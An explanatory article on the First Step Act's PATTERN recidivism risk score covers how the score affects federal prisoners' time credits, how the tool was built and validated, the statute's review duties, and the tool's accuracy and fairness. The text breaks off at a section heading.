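# The First Step Act's Recidivism Score and the Auditing of Machine-Learned Risk Tools

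## The First Step Act and the score that affects release

The First Step Act is a United States federal law of December 2018 that shortened some prison sentences and gave federal prisoners new ways to leave prison early. It requires the Department of Justice to give each federal prisoner a risk score, which estimates how likely the prisoner is to reoffend after release. The score affects how fast prisoners earn time credits, which are days that can bring forward a move out of prison, and how easily they can use them. The Department calculates the score with the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), which the federal Bureau of Prisons has used since January 2020. The Act also requires the Department to retest the tool every year and publish the results.

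### What the Act changed

Congress passed the Act with votes from both parties, and President Donald Trump signed it on 21 December 2018. It cut some long mandatory minimum sentences, particularly for nonviolent drug crimes. Whitehurst (2026) calls it the most significant rewrite of federal sentencing law in a generation in the Associated Press report *A freed man faces life back in prison*. Several of its provisions did not depend on a risk score. In July 2019 the Department of Justice announced the release of about 3,100 people because the Act gave more credit for good conduct (*The First Step Act of 2018*, 2019). Nearly 1,700 others had already received shorter sentences because the Act extended the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 to people sentenced before that law.

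The score comes from Title I of the Act, which required the Attorney General to develop a "risk and needs assessment system" within 210 days. The system must assign every prisoner a risk level at intake (minimum, low, medium or high) and reassess it periodically, using factors that can change in prison. The Bureau must use the results to choose programmes for each person, to house people of similar risk together where practicable, and to decide when someone is ready to move out of prison. A high score brings one advantage, since the Bureau must give people at higher risk priority for places in programmes meant to reduce reoffending, but a low score is always better for reducing time in prison.

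The Bureau released about 42,000 people in 2024. It says that roughly 45 percent of the people it releases are rearrested or return to federal prison within three years. On 28 February 2026 it counted 78,973 people as eligible for time credits, according to BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), an article on a news site about federal prisons.

### Who runs the score

The Attorney General is responsible for the tool and approves each version and its cut points, the scores at which one risk level ends and the next begins. The Act requires the Attorney General to consult an Independent Review Committee of at least six experts. The National Institute of Justice, the Department's research agency, hired the outside researchers who built PATTERN and hires those who retest it. The Bureau of Prisons uses the tool to score prisoners.

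Prison staff once filled in the score sheet by hand. Since August 2021, software has drawn the answers from SENTRY, the Bureau's prisoner database, at the press of a button, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The Bureau's deadline for the initial assessment is 28 days, and reassessments are due every 90 or 180 days. Staff recommend programmes using a second instrument, SPARC-13, which covers a person's needs in 13 areas, such as substance use.

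The administration around the score is still changing. In a policy dated 7 May 2026, the Bureau of Prisons (2026) created a First Step Act committee at every institution. In September, the Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act Office that reports to its director and oversees time-credit calculations.

### Earning credits and applying them

A prisoner first earns time credits, and the Bureau later applies them towards an earlier move out of prison. The prisoner's risk level affects each step differently.

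Anyone without a disqualifying offence can earn credits, whatever their risk level. They normally earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes or activities. People who stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments earn 15 days for every 30.

To have credits applied, a prisoner must generally have earned as many days of credit as remain on the sentence. Prisoners rated minimum or low risk then need no special permission on account of their score. Those rated medium or high risk must petition the warden, and the Bureau applies their credits only if the petition succeeds.

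| Situation | Credit earned per 30 days | Applying the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum or low risk, held over two assessments | 15 days | No petition needed |
| Medium or high risk | 10 days | Only if the warden approves a petition |
| Disqualifying offence | None | Nothing to apply |
| Final order of removal from the United States | May earn | Not allowed |

Many accounts, including official ones, treat the two steps as one. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) states that people in the higher risk group cannot receive time credits at all. Two years earlier, the Department had described the 48 percent of its sample at minimum or low risk as the people "eligible for early release". The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) correctly states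 that everyone with an eligible offence can earn the 10 days and that only the extra 5 depend on the risk group. The difference matters for judging the effect of a scoring error. A person whom the tool wrongly places at medium risk loses up to a third of the credit he could have earned, and his use of the rest depends on the warden's decision.

The Bureau also departs from the wording of the Act in how it counts participation. GAO found that people earn credits by being in "earning status", whether or not they attend any courses. To enter that status, an eligible person had to arrive at the assigned prison and complete the needs assessments that required his own answers. He then kept the status unless something ended it, such as declining a recommended programme. He could earn credits at the full rate even while the prison had no programme to offer. Attending courses therefore has little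 effect on whether someone earns the 10 days. Courses matter mainly because completing some of them lowers the PATTERN score.

Under a revised rule in force since 30 September 2026, prisoners can begin earning time credits when their prison term begins, including while they await transport. Under the earlier regulation, set by the Bureau of Prisons' final rule of January 2022, *FSA Time Credits* (2022), earning began only when a prisoner reached the prison where he would serve the sentence. eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still showed that text in August 2026. Some people wait a long time for that transfer. BOP Reform's *At Lompoc, which days count before someone arrives?* (2026) describes Dustin Chase, who was sentenced in July 2023 and reached the federal prison at Lompoc, California, in February 2025. A judge ordered the Bureau to recalculate his credits for those 19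 months but let it decide which of his activities qualified. The Bureau expects its 2026 changes to give the people affected nearly 24 more days of credit on average, according to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency.

Credits can count toward earlier prerelease custody or an earlier start to supervised release. In prerelease custody, a person serves the last part of the sentence in a halfway house or in home confinement. Supervised release is the period of supervision in the community that follows many federal prison terms. A separate law, the Second Chance Act, also allows people to spend part of their final 12 months in prerelease custody, so a projected date for leaving prison may depend on both laws.

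Courts disagree about whether credits left over when the prison term ends can shorten supervised release itself. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2025 that they can, as the opinion in *Alando Modeste v. Warden Birkholz of Lompoc FCI Two* notes. The Sixth Circuit held that credits cannot be used this way, and *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Deger-Sen, Trombly, Hui and colleagues, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. On 2 November 2026 the Supreme Court heard argument in a case about the Act's credits. Law360's *'Our Bad'* (2026) reports that a government lawyer surprised some justices by arguing that the prisoner's approaching release had made the appeal moot.

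### Offences and removal orders that bar people whatever their score

The Act denies credits to anyone serving a sentence under any of 68 listed laws. According to GAO's summary, these laws generally cover violent or gang-related offences, sex offences, certain national security and immigration offences, and some drug-trafficking offences. The exclusion applies regardless of a prisoner's PATTERN score, even if it is the lowest possible.

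One listed offence can disqualify a prisoner from credits for a whole sentence. Gregory Bonnie was serving 120 months for drug offences that are not on the list and a further 24 for a listed offence, having a gun during a drug or violent crime. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Gregory Bonnie v. Warden Dunbar* (2025), the Bureau treated the two terms as a single 144-month sentence and refused him credits for any of it.

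A non-citizen under a final order of removal, which requires them to leave the country, may earn credits but cannot have them applied. People barred from earning credits or from having them applied can still receive smaller rewards for taking part in programmes, such as more phone calls and longer visits.

### How the researchers built PATTERN

In spring 2019 the National Institute of Justice contracted with three researchers, Grant Duwe, Zachary Hamilton and Alex Kigerl. They received their main dataset in early May, less than three months before the Department published the tool on 19 July. The Bureau already had BRAVO, an instrument for predicting misconduct in prison, and had adapted it into BRAVO-R, which predicts reoffending after release. Several PATTERN items come directly from BRAVO.

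The data covered people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015. After exclusions, mostly of people without a usable BRAVO assessment, 222,970 remained. *Tailoring to a mandate* (Hamilton and Kigerl, 2021) gives the same figure. The researchers fitted their models to the releases from 2009 to 2013 and tested the models' predictions on those from 2014 and 2015, which they had held out. They left out people the government planned to deport on release.

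The researchers used boosted regression, a machine-learning method, to choose and weight the items. A program fits a simple model to the data, then repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the remaining errors. It keeps and weights the items that continue to improve the prediction and drops those that add nothing. The researchers ran the procedure four times, once for each combination of sex and type of recidivism, general or violent. General recidivism means any rearrest, except for most traffic offences, or any return to federal custody within three years of release. Violent recidivism means rearrest for a violent act within the same period.

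The researchers then turned the weights into whole-number points. In version 1.3 of the general tool for men, age has six bands, which can be numbered from 0 (over 60) to 5 (under 26). Its regression weight of 0.07 became 7 points a band, so a man over 60 gets 0 points and a man under 26 gets 35. Criminal history had a weight of 0.08, and its points run from 0 to 40 in steps of 8. Completed programmes had a weight of 0.03 and take off 3 points a step, up to 12.

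The score sheet is easy to read and recompute, but it is cruder than the model behind it. Every step within an item has the same value, although risk may not fall by equal amounts at ages 30, 41, 51 and 61. Rounding also distorts the smallest weights, because the researchers raised those between 0.001 and 0.005 to 0.01 to keep the items on the sheet. In the men's violent-recidivism tool, the count of all incident reports had a weight of 0.001 and the count of serious ones had a weight of 0.01, but both now add 1 point per step.

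Version 1.3 uses 15 items across the four tools, though no single tool uses them all:

- age, criminal history points, a current violent offence, sex-offender status, and past violence and escapes
- education, and need for and completion of drug treatment
- the number of incident reports (findings of guilt for breaking prison rules), how many were serious, and how recent they are
- refusal to make court-ordered payments, such as restitution to victims
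- completed programmes and completed work courses

GAO counts 11 of the 15 factors as dynamic, meaning they can change during imprisonment. The fixed part of a person's record accounts for more of the points than that count suggests. Scores on the general tool for men range from -22 to 109. Age and criminal history can supply 75 of the 109 points. Education, programmes, work courses and the drug item together can subtract at most 22 points.

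The cut points involve a policy choice as well as statistics. In 2019 the researchers set them relative to the base rate, the share of everyone in the data who reoffended, which was 47 percent for general and 15 percent for violent recidivism. For general recidivism they put the threshold for low risk at about half the base rate, or 24 percent, and the threshold for minimum risk at about 10 percent. They tested nearly a dozen sets of cut points, and the Department of Justice said the final choice balanced public safety against the number of people who could earn early release. For version 1.3, the consultants placed the cut points so that each level would hold about the same share of prisoners as before. The Attorney General then changed the cut points of the general tools in April 2022.

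Each prisoner gets a general and a violent result, and the worse one determines the overall risk level. This is usually the general result. The National Institute of Justice calculated in 2021 that, of 63,848 men released in 2014 and 2015, only 694, or 1.1 percent, would have been placed in the higher risk group because of the violent tool alone. A change in April 2022 widened the low band of the general tool, so the number among the same men would now be the same or larger.

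### Versions 1.2, 1.2-R and 1.3

After public comment on the 2019 design, the Department removed age at first arrest and voluntary surrender to prison, two items that it believed worsened racial disparities. It also added items for the time since a person's last incident reports. The Bureau began using this revision, version 1.2, in January 2020. Version 1.2-R corrected misprints in the score sheet but kept the weights. For version 1.3, new consultants Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque removed coding errors from the data and reran the boosted regression. The National Institute of Justice published version 1.3 in December 2021, and the Department adopted it in April 2022.

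### A worked score

Consider a man of 29 whose offence was not violent and is not on the list of 68. He has 5 criminal history points, which come from his earlier sentences. He has a high school diploma, a drug problem for which he has completed no treatment, one minor incident report from eight months ago, and one completed programme. He has no history of violence or escape, is not a sex offender, and makes his court-ordered payments. The version 1.3 score sheet, which the National Institute of Justice reprinted in 2024, gives him these points:

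| Item | His record | General tool | Violent tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 29 | 28 | 16 |
| Criminal history points | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| Current violent offence | No | 0 | 0 |
| Past violence or escapes | None | 0 | 0 |
| Education | High school diploma | -2 | -2 |
| Drug programme status | Need, no treatment completed | 0 | 0 |
| All incident reports | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Serious incident reports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
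| Time since last incident report | 8 months | 1 | 1 |
| Programmes completed | 1 | -3 | -1 |
| Work courses completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **41** | **21** |
| **Risk level** | | **Medium (40 to 54)** | **Low (8 to 24)** |

The worse result counts, so he is at medium risk and belongs to the higher risk group. If he stays in earning status for twelve 30-day periods, he earns 120 days of credit. He can use the credit only if the warden approves his petition.

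When he turns 30, his age gives him 21 points on the general tool and his total falls to 34, so his next assessment puts him at low risk even though his conduct has not changed. Once he has stayed at low risk over two consecutive assessments, he earns 180 days of credit over twelve more periods and can use them without a petition.

At 29, he could also have dropped below the medium band by his own effort. A second programme would have brought his score to 38, and residential drug treatment would have brought it to 37. Good behaviour alone would not have been enough, because a full year without an incident report takes off only 1 point, leaving him at 40, which is still medium. His criminal history matters more than any of these. With 7 criminal history points instead of 5, he would have scored 49, and neither the birthday nor the second programme would have moved him out of the medium band.

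The result depends just as much on where the cutoff is set. Under the December 2021 cut points, low risk ended at 32, so he would have stayed at medium risk with a score of either 34 or 38.

### Measures of accuracy

Tests of a tool like PATTERN compare released people's scores with what those people later did. The most useful starting point is a table with two rows and two columns. The one below combines the National Institute of Justice's counts across racial and ethnic groups for 35,136 men who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The rows give the risk group on the general tool alone. The Bureau was not yet using PATTERN when these men left, so researchers later calculated their scores from prison records.

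| General tool, men | Reoffended within three years | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk group | 11,473 | 5,393 | 16,866 |
| Lower risk group | 4,963 | 13,307 | 18,270 |
| Total | 16,436 | 18,700 | 35,136 |

"Reoffended" here means general recidivism, which includes an arrest that never led to a conviction.

Two measures are calculated across the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffended, which was 68 percent (11,473 of 16,866). The negative predictive value is the share of people rated lower risk who did not reoffend, which was 73 percent (13,307 of 18,270). A warden considering a petition would care about these figures because he knows the person's rating and wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend.

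The error rates are calculated down the columns. Of the 18,700 men who did not reoffend, 5,393 had been rated higher risk, which gives a false positive rate of 29 percent. A false positive is a man who would have had to petition to use his credits even though he did not reoffend. Of the 16,436 men who did reoffend, 4,963 had been rated lower risk, which gives a false negative rate of 30 percent. These rates are easy to confuse with the predictive values. A positive predictive value of 68 percent means that 32 percent of the men rated higher risk did not reoffend. The false positive rate is 29 percent because it divides the same 5,393 men by the number who did not reoffend rather than the number rated higher risk.

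All four figures change when the cut point moves. If medium risk counted as lower risk, so that only high-risk men had to petition, the positive predictive value on the same data would rise to 77 percent and the false positive rate would drop to 10 percent, but the false negative rate would double to 61 percent. No cut point makes both error rates low with a tool of this accuracy, so choosing a cut point means deciding how many errors of each kind to accept.

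The AUC, short for area under the curve, does not depend on the cut points. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose two men who reoffended had scores of 52 and 34, and two who did not had scores of 41 and 12. Taking one man from each group gives four possible pairs, and the man who reoffended has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a tool that ranked everyone correctly would reach 1.

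In 2019 the Department of Justice explained an AUC of 0.5 as a 50 percent probability "that the result is accurate", which could mislead readers. The AUC measures how well the scores rank people, so an AUC of 0.75 does not mean that 75 percent of ratings are right. It would stay the same if the Attorney General moved every cut point. For that reason the National Institute of Justice uses the AUC to compare versions of the tool, and also reports predictive values to show how accurate the risk groups are at the chosen cut points.

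## What the statute requires the government to check

The *First Step Act of 2018* added five sections on the risk score (3631 to 3635) to Title 18 of the United States Code, which contains most federal criminal law. The Attorney General must do nearly all the checking and also approves the tool, so the Department of Justice mostly checks its own work. The Act also gave roles to two bodies outside the Department: the Independent Review Committee, which advised the Attorney General for a limited time, and GAO, which reports to Congress.

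### The 210-day deadline

The Department published PATTERN 210 days after the Act was signed, on the last day section 3632 allowed. The Bureau then had 180 days, until 15 January 2020, to assess every prisoner.

The short schedule left little time to test the tool before its release. Section 3635 defines a risk and needs assessment tool as an "objective and statistically validated method", so the Department had to do some validation first. But Congress let the Bureau develop and validate the tool for reassessments while prisoners were already taking part in programmes. These reassessments determine whether a prisoner's risk level falls.

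Section 3631 requires the Attorney General to consult five officials and the committee on all this work. The officials are the directors of the Bureau of Prisons, the National Institute of Justice, the National Institute of Corrections (a training agency within the Bureau), the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, and the Office of Probation and Pretrial Services. The first three work under the Attorney General. The committee was the only adviser from outside the government. The Attorney General does not have to follow or publish anyone's advice.

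### The Independent Review Committee

While the Act was being drafted, advocacy groups worried that nobody independent would test the tool. Congress added the committee partly to meet that concern, according to an April letter from Justice Roundtable (2019), a criminal justice reform coalition. Section 107 of the Act, which Counsel Stack's *Duties of the Attorney General* reprints, required the National Institute of Justice to choose a host organisation for the committee. The host had to be nonpartisan and nonprofit, with expertise in studying and developing risk and needs assessment tools. It would appoint members who were all experts in such systems, including two published scholars, two corrections practitioners who had developed and used a risk tool, and one specialist in how agencies put such tools into practice.

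The committee was due within 30 days of the Act's signing, but the Department did not announce its host, the Hudson Institute, until 8 April 2019, 108 days after the signing. *NIJ's Role Under the First Step Act* (2021), published by the National Institute of Justice, attributes the delay to a lack of funding. Congress had appropriated nothing for the Act in February, and its appropriations committees did not approve a transfer of older funds until 2 April. The National Institute of Justice then skipped its usual competition for lack of time and awarded Hudson $1.5 million. The committee had about 100 days left to advise on the tool before the deadline.

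Two House Democrats objected that month, Salon (2019) reported. Nadler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, and Bass, who chaired its crime subcommittee, wrote in a joint statement that Hudson appeared to have little or no expertise in risk assessment tools and that Hudson and its leadership had opposed the Act's reforms. When their staff asked why, when and how the Department had selected Hudson, the Department's representatives said they did not know. Nadler and Bass asked the Institute to rescind the choice, but Hudson remained the host.

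Hudson's chief operating officer replied that October in written evidence to the subcommittee, *Testimony Submitted by John P. Walters* (Walters, 2019), which stated that Hudson had never taken an institutional position on the Act and that its role was to select and host the experts. This answers the charge of bias better than the charge of inexperience. The testimony lists Hudson's fields as defence, international relations, economics, health care, technology, culture and law, but not risk assessment. The National Institute of Justice named expertise in risk assessment as one of its reasons for choosing Hudson, but gave no example of that expertise.

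The committee was better qualified than its host. Four of its six members were the criminologists Faye Taxman and James Byrne; Patti Butterfield, a former senior Bureau official; and John Wetzel, the head of Pennsylvania's prisons. The other two were George Terwilliger, a former acting Attorney General, and Walters, a former White House drug policy director. The Act required every member to have expertise in risk assessment, but the testimony mentions none for Terwilliger or Walters.

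Walters reports that the committee's members held weekly calls, sought the views of nearly 85 organisations and individuals, and took "major concerns" about PATTERN to the Attorney General before its release. At the committee's request, two of the tool's designers, Hamilton and Duwe, spent nearly 200 hours running tests and trying variations. The results went to the Department, and the Act did not require anyone to publish them. The only report the committee had to send Congress was on the people whose offences bar them from earning credits, with their numbers broken down by offence, age, race and sex.

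Under section 107, the committee was to end two years after the system's release. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act of 2018*, a set of training slides, dates that release to 19 July 2019, so the committee's term ran out on 19 July 2021. The government's compilation of the *First Step Act of 2018* records no amendment that could have extended it. The Department published version 1.3 and changed its cut points after the term ended. The current code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Development of risk and needs assessment system*, still requires the Attorney General to consult the committee.

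### The yearly review

The central duty is in section 3631(b)(4). Every year the Attorney General must "review, validate, and release publicly" the risk and needs assessment system on the Department's website. The review must cover five things:

- changes made to the system since the Act became law
- the Department's recommendations about programmes
- whether the score rests on factors that can change in prison
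- statistical validation of every tool in the system
- reoffending rates among similarly classified prisoners

The National Institute of Justice published the first review in January 2021. The December 2021 review describes work under the contract that the Institute had set up in April 2019 to develop PATTERN. The Act does not require the reviewers to be independent of the developers. It also does not require the Department to publish the data or code behind the tool, which outsiders would need to repeat a validation.

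The statute's wording on changeable factors is stricter in section 3631 than in section 3632. Section 3631 requires the review to ensure that the system bases each assessment on "indicators of progress and of regression that are dynamic". Read alone, this might rule out criminal history, which a prisoner cannot change. Section 3632 bases reassessments on "factors including" such indicators, which leaves room for fixed factors, and the Department has built the tool on that wider reading. Section 3632 also requires that prisoners at every risk level have "a meaningful opportunity to reduce their classification", but it does not specify how many points a prisoner must be able to remove by his own effort. This omission matters because age and criminal history supply most of the possible points on the general tool for men.

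### Equal outcomes at equal classification

The Act's fairness test requires the Attorney General to compare "the rates of recidivism among similarly classified prisoners" and find "unwarranted disparities", including those between demographic groups. In practice, a researcher takes everyone rated medium risk, for example, divides them by group, and checks whether the groups reoffended at the same rate after release. If one group reoffended less often than the others, the tool overstated that group's risk. Researchers use the term differential prediction when people with the same score reoffend at different rates depending on their group.

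There are other definitions of fairness, and a tool can satisfy this one while failing them. The table shows two invented groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rated higher risk | 600 | 300 |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 420 (70%) | 210 (70%) |
| Rated lower risk | 400 | 700 |
| Reoffended, among those rated lower risk | 100 (25%) | 175 (25%) |
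| Did not reoffend | 480 | 615 |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 180 (38%) | 90 (15%) |

The tool passes the Act's comparison perfectly because people with the same rating reoffend at the same rate in both groups. But twice as many people in group A are rated higher risk, a disparity called differential impact. The false positive rate is also more than twice as high in group A, so its members who would not have reoffended are far more likely to need a warden's permission to use their credits. These disparities arise because 52 percent of group A reoffended, against 39 percent of group B. When reoffending rates differ, a tool that makes errors generally cannot equalise both the meaning of a rating and the error rates across groups. The Act requires the Department to examine only whether ratings mean the same thing across groups. The Department may also report differential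 impact and error rates, but it has no resulting duty to correct the disparities.

"Similarly classified" could mean people with the same score or people at the same risk level. Section 3632 uses "classify" for sorting prisoners into the four levels, so the second reading is more natural. The two readings can lead to different results because the levels are wide. On the general tool, men with scores from 6 to 39 are low risk. If most low-risk men in one group score in the thirties and most in another score in the teens, the first group will probably reoffend more often. A comparison by level would then show a disparity even if men with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups.

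The Act's phrase "demographic groups" is also broader than the Department's usual summary of it. In 2021, the National Institute of Justice described the required analyses as tests of predictive validity, dynamic validity, and "racial and ethnic neutrality", but the Act's phrase could equally include groups defined by age or sex.

### The duty to revise

Section 3631(b)(5) requires the Attorney General to make any revisions that he "determines appropriate" after the review, including updates to ensure that the disparities found are "reduced to the greatest extent possible". An Attorney General could argue from the first phrase that he need act only when he thinks a revision is appropriate. But the second phrase sounds close to an order, and a critic could answer that Congress had already decided that revisions to reduce disparities are appropriate.

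The word "possible" is also hard to apply. The Department could shrink almost any disparity by making the tool cruder, or by giving each group its own cut points, which would raise other legal questions. The Act does not state how much accuracy the Department should give up or which remedies it may not use. The Department moved the cut points in 2022 partly to reduce racial disparities, and its later reviews still found disparities.

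### Staff competence and audits

Section 3632 also requires the Attorney General to set up training for the Bureau staff who run the tool. These staff must "demonstrate competence" in the system "on a biannual basis". The test must include interrater reliability, which is whether two staff members who assess the same prisoner reach the same result. GAO reads "biannual" as twice a year, and found in January 2026 that the Bureau had no process for testing staff competence.

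The Attorney General must also audit the Bureau's use of the system every year. Unlike the yearly review, this audit does not have to be published. The Bureau is part of the Department, so an audit could meet the requirement without anyone outside the Department seeing it.

The Act also provides for GAO to assess, on an ongoing basis, how far the Department and the Bureau have carried out certain requirements. GAO is the only reviewer under the Act that is both independent of the Department and still active. For its 2026 audit, GAO read the published reports and interviewed officials and contractors to judge whether the Department had validated PATTERN, but it did not repeat the accuracy tests.

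### The report to Congress, which has expired

The yearly review under section 3631 is separate from the annual report required by section 3634. The Attorney General had to submit that report to the judiciary committees of both houses and the appropriations subcommittees that fund the Department, first in December 2020 and then yearly for five years. That duty ended in 2025. The yearly review has no end date, so the Department must still test the tool and publish it, although in January 2026 GAO named a review from August 2024 as the latest.

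The Attorney General had to report to Congress mostly on programmes, prison work and savings, but one required item, reoffending rates by prisoners' assessed and reassessed risk, bore directly on the score. These rates would have shown Congress whether prisoners whose risk rating fell during imprisonment reoffended less afterwards. According to GAO, the 2024 report gave reoffending rates but did not break them down in this way. The Department issued four reports, in December 2020, April 2022, April 2023 and June 2024, and was still reviewing the fifth in December 2025.

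The Department could not produce some of the required answers in time. The Bureau began releasing people early on time credits in January 2022, and kept revising the credit calculations and both assessment tools until January 2023. The Department therefore considered people released in fiscal year 2023 the first suitable group for a study, and three years of follow-up runs into 2026. The duty to report expired shortly before that evidence was due. GAO proposed that Congress amend section 3634 to extend the duty, and thought the Department was unlikely to prioritize such reports unless the law required them.

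### Who can enforce the duties

None of the five sections sets a penalty for neglecting a duty or gives anyone, including prisoners, a right to sue over a missed review. Congress can hold hearings, change the Department's funding or amend the law. GAO can publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order them. Prisoners have gone to court over the effects of their own scores. *Tinsley v. Carter*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, concerned credits that the Bureau had not applied.

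| Duty | Who performs it | Who can press for it | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult the named officials and the committee | Attorney General | Congress | Nothing stated |
| Review, validate and publish every year | Attorney General, through the National Institute of Justice | Congress, GAO | The current version stays in use |
| Check reliance on changeable factors | Attorney General, in the yearly review | Congress, GAO | The current items stay in use |
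| Compare reoffending rates and reduce disparities | Attorney General | Congress, GAO | The current weights and cut points stay in use |
| Demonstrate competence | Bureau staff, under the Attorney General's training programme | Attorney General, GAO | Staff continue to run assessments |
| Audit the Bureau every year | Attorney General | Congress, GAO | Nothing stated |
| Report to Congress (until 2025) | Attorney General | Congress | Nothing stated |
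| Assess how the Act is carried out | GAO | Congress | Nothing stated |

The committee's history shows that missing a deadline has few consequences. The committee started 78 days late, and the deadline for the tool did not change.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act sets no minimum accuracy. The tool must have "statistical validation", but section 3635 defines six terms and that is not one of them. A tool with an AUC of 0.6 could be validated just as one with 0.8 could, as long as someone ran the test and published the tool. Congress did set exact figures elsewhere in the Act, which allows a prisoner in a programme up to 510 minutes of phone calls a month and sets a goal of prison work for 75 percent of eligible minimum- and low-risk prisoners.

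The statute sets no numerical limit on disparity. Section 3635 does not define "unwarranted" or "similarly classified", so the Department decides how large a gap must be before it counts and which gaps have an acceptable explanation. Two reviewers could disagree about whether a six-point difference in reoffending rates requires the Department to revise the tool.

The statute also has no clause for suspending the tool if it fails a review. The Attorney General can revise or replace it, but he must keep some system running, because section 3632 requires a risk level for every prisoner. Suspending the score would also hurt prisoners now rated minimum or low risk, who would lose the faster rate of credit and would have to petition. A safe power to suspend would need a fallback rule, such as treating everyone as low risk until the Department had repaired the tool, and Congress did not write one.

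The Act and the Bureau's time-credit regulations also lack a specific procedure for a prisoner who thinks his score is wrong. He can file a general complaint, but they give him no right to see the entries behind the score, set no deadline for correcting a mistake, and require no decision by anyone outside the Bureau. By contrast, if he loses credits for breaking a rule, section 3632 entitles him to written notice and a way to earn them back. The Bureau's regulations, as eCFR shows them, add an appeal through the Administrative Remedy Program, the Bureau's general complaint process.

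To approve a petition, the warden must find that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower his risk, and is unlikely to reoffend. The warden does not have to check whether the Bureau counted the prisoner's criminal history correctly. Even if the petition succeeds, the score stays the same and the prisoner keeps earning credits at the lower rate.

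## Accuracy tests on people released in the past

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for PATTERN, but the Department's yearly reviews measure its accuracy. In August 2024 the National Institute of Justice published a test of the tool on 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019). Its consultants, Hester and Labrecque, had also built version 1.3, so they were testing their own work. The journal version, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), covers accuracy, changes in the score and racial neutrality, as the official reviews do. Hester and Labrecque wrote most of it, so it is not an outside check either.

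### How a revalidation works

Reoffending takes years to observe, so the researchers test the score on people who have already been released. They calculate the score that each person released in a given year would have had in prison, then look for new arrests and returns to federal custody in the three years after release.

The 2024 review started with everyone released in fiscal 2019 except people whom another authority had asked the Bureau to hold and people known to have died within three years, which left 42,717 people. It then excluded another 2,424, mostly people who had entered prison before September 2006, because the Bureau had not assessed them with the current version of BRAVO, which supplies several PATTERN items. The final group had 35,136 men and 5,157 women. Few people in it had served more than 13 years.

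The researchers calculated two PATTERN scores for each person, one using records from the first BRAVO assessment and one using records from the last. Staff completed BRAVO when a person arrived, again after seven months and then once a year, so the last score could be almost a year old on the day of release.

The reconstructed scores also differ somewhat from the ones prisoners receive now. The Bureau gives credit on the education item to people on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes, while the researchers counted them as not enrolled. This changes a person's score by 1 point on the general tool for men and 3 points on the general tool for women. Staff also made mistakes when they scored people by hand. The National Institute of Justice checked the November 2020 prison population and found that more than 20 percent of people had a different risk level on file from the one the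 software calculated. A revalidation measures how well the formula predicts when applied correctly, which is the best result the Bureau could expect in practice.

### Results for fiscal 2019

The AUC of the last score before release ranged from .745 to .776 across the four tools and follow-up periods of one, two and three years. The Institute treats an AUC of .714 or more as strong. The general tool for men had a three-year AUC of .775.

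First scores were less accurate, with AUCs from .709 to .748. The published range therefore reflects the tool's accuracy just before release, when it is highest. People earn credits throughout their sentences, and the early scores help set the rate at which they earn them.

Many people in the test were ineligible to earn credits because of their offences. Among the 20,106 men and 4,521 women who were eligible, the three-year AUCs of the general tools barely changed (.769 for men and .780 for women). The violent tools did slightly worse, at .752 for men and .730 for women.

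Reoffending rates also differed clearly between risk levels. This table gives the share of people at each level who reoffended within three years, counting only violent rearrests for the tools that predict violence.

| Tool | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, men | 9.6% | 31.4% | 58.9% | 77.5% |
| General, women | 7.4% | 33.7% | 55.8% | 69.7% |
| Violent, men | 1.5% | 10.3% | 21.1% | 38.7% |
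| Violent, women | 1.9% | 7.3% | 17.1% | 21.4% |

On the general tool for men, the reoffending rate rises most between the low and medium categories, and medium is the lowest category at which a man needs a warden's permission. Even so, nearly a third of the low-risk men reoffended, and about 41 percent of the medium-risk men did not.

The error rates vary much more between tools than the AUCs do:

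| Tool | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, men | .68 | .73 | .29 | .30 |
| General, women | .61 | .75 | .11 | .64 |
| Violent, men | .32 | .92 | .38 | .22 |
| Violent, women | .18 | .95 | .07 | .76 |

Only 32 percent of the men that the violent tool put in the higher risk group had a violent rearrest. That share, the positive predictive value, is low largely because the cut points put 16,018 men in the group, while only 6,655 men in the whole test had a violent rearrest. With a group that large, even a tool that ranked everyone perfectly could not have reached a value above 42 percent.

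Men are seldom placed in the higher risk group only because of their violent score, but it is more common than the Institute's earlier figure of 1.1 percent. With the current cut points, this was true of 1,597 of the men released in fiscal 2019, or 4.5 percent.

The general tools rank men and women equally well, with AUCs of .775 and .776, but the cut points for women place far fewer of them in the higher risk group. The tool therefore missed 64 percent of the women who reoffended, compared with 30 percent of the men, but it also wrongly placed fewer women in the higher risk group.

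The violent tool for women was tested on few violent rearrests, only 285 among 5,157 women. Of those 285 women, 216 (76 percent) had a lower risk rating. The tool's negative predictive value was .95, barely above the 94 percent accuracy of a rule that called every woman lower risk. Only 56 women had a high rating on this tool, and 12 of them had a violent rearrest. The small number of cases also makes the AUC uncertain, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from .718 to .772.

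### Comparison with the 2019 figures

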